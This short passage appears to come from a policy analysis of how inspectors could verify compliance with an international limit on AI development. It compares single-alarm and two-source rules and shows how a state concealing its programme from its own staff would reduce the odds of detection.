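If inspectors wait for a second source to confirm the first, they catch fewer violations than if they act on any alarm, but still more than even the limit of 10 requires. They also almost never accuse a compliant developer. These results depend on the sources being independent. A state that kept a programme secret from its own intelligence staff and researchers would evade three of the six at once, and with only the other three, the chance of two alarms falls to 35 percent.
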